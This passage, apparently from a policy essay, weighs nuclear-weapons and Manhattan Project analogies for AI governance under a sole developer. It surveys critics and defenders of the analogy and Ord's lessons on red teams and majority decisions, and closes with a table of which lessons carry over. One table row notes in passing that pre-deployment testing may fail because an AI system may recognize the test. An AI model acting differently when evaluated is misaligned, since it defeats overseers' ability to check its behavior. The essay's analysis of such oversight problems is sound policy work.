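Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks the US government instead needs time to deal with the threats. Her objection also matters for a sole developer, because a project that politicians promote as the next Manhattan Project could be run with the same urgency as the first.

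Gibbons still finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She sees both as warnings against giving one person so much responsibility. If there were only one developer, no other company head could decide differently.

Other critics object to copying nuclear institutions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the analogy is a flawed basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology with many ordinary uses. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends norms of responsible behavior rather than trying to lock down AI development, though it also recommends that rivals share safety technology, as the Americans and Soviets did. *The Limits of the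 AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and she defends the practice. She finds that researchers use the analogy in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry, learn from plans that failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss by showing that governments once considered equally bold ones. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

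Her conclusion is reasonable, but her sample made it easy to reach. She included only works that sought lessons from nuclear history, so almost all of their authors must have thought the comparison worthwhile. And if finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI counts as a success for the analogy, almost no finding could count against it.

The critics mainly object to applying earlier treaties and agencies to AI. Comparing how managers respond to deadlines or bad news requires less similarity between the technologies, because those responses depend more on people than on machines. But Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits here too. Their account of drift toward failure came from physical systems, where engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, while in AI it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a warning or normal. They also acknowledge that they treat companies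 and governments much the same, although the two have different incentives. This matters less for a national AI project, because most of the older monopolies were state programs.

### What Ord takes from the bomb

Ord compares the history of the bomb to another traveler's account of a journey in a nearby land, which is useful for learning about possible dangers but is not a map. He warns, for example, about basic assumptions that nobody rechecks. British and German scientists both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and ruled it out for their reactors. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it and came to depend on a single supply of heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Until the British corrected them in 1941, the Americans assumed that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would not have worked.

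These mistakes delayed the bomb and endangered nobody, but a sole AI developer could miss a safety problem in the same way, with no second program to point it out. For the ignition question, Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to argue against going ahead and had a separate group of physicists analyze the danger independently. A sole developer could do both, but the members of both groups would still work for that developer.

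Ord also describes an advantage of having fewer developers. When several groups can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if the rest think the step is a mistake. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met to decide whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted that the other two had outvoted him. A sole developer would not face this problem with competitors, but it would need something like this majority rule to keep its most optimistic manager from deciding alone.

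### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the older programs | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor's deadline can cause as much hurry as a rival | Yes | It depends on budgets and careers |
| People responsible for the schedule should not decide whether to stop | Yes | Their incentives are the same whatever they build |
| Warnings can get lost between engineers and senior managers | Yes | Large AI developers also divide up the work |
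| A second team should recheck basic assumptions | Yes | A sole developer has no competitor to find its mistakes |
| Developers should prove that each step is safe | Less well | No theory yet allows a full proof |
| Testing before use reveals faults | Less well | The system may recognize the test |
| Small failures teach an organization how to prevent large ones | Less well | The worst failure may not resemble them |
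| Having no rival allows long pauses | Less well | A lead may last only months |
| Keeping to a familiar design reduces risk, as in the US Navy | Less well | A frontier developer's purpose is to build more capable systems |
| A disaster will force reform | No, for the worst failures | Nobody may be able to recover |
| A calculation can rule out the worst case | No, at present | Developers cannot set firm limits on behavior |
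| Distance can protect the public | No | People use AI everywhere, including in the developer's own research |
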